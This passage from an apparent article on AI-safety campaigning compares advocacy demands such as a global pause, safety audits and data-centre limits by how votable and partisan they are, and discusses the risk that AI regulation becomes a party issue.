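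| Demand | Visible harm | Fits in a sentence | Yes-or-no vote with a date | Parties already divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global pause | Partly, since the 2026 hacks | Yes | No | Not firmly, but the US bill's sponsors are on the left |
| Safety plans and audits | Partly, since the 2026 hacks | With difficulty | Yes, in state legislatures | Little in the states, more in Congress |
| Protection of children or performers | Yes | Yes | Often, in state legislatures | Little |
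| Limits on data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes, on local ballots | Little at local level |
| Company pledges | Depends on the pledge | Usually | No, but campaigners can set a deadline | Hardly relevant |

Leicht's narrow groups and McCoy's coalition do well here because they work on problems that people already have. But both could win every vote without making frontier models any safer. Expert groups ask for laws that regulate frontier models directly, but few voters would notice if a legislature weakened such a law.

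A pause on AI development is easy to explain but gives supporters nothing to vote on. The nuclear freeze campaign solved that problem by putting its question to town meetings and state ballots, which gave volunteers a date to work towards. AI campaigners could try the same, though a town's vote cannot bind a developer. Heninger has also warned that support for AI regulation may shrink once party leaders take positions.

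Campaigners may not have long before AI becomes a party issue. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes a field experiment in which people revised their views on government use of AI as they learned more, and those views did not follow party lines. Yotam Margalit, one of the researchers, thought the chance to build a cross-party coalition might be temporary. Elmore's nightmare is that President Trump says he wants to "pause AI" and his opponents turn against the phrase overnight. She thinks AI will become a party issue whatever campaigners do, so they should recruit people from across the political spectrum before it does. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the group must avoid the fate of climate change "at all costs". Avoiding it became harder in the autumn of 2026, when Democrats made most of the calls for urgent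 action on AI and then won both chambers of Congress.
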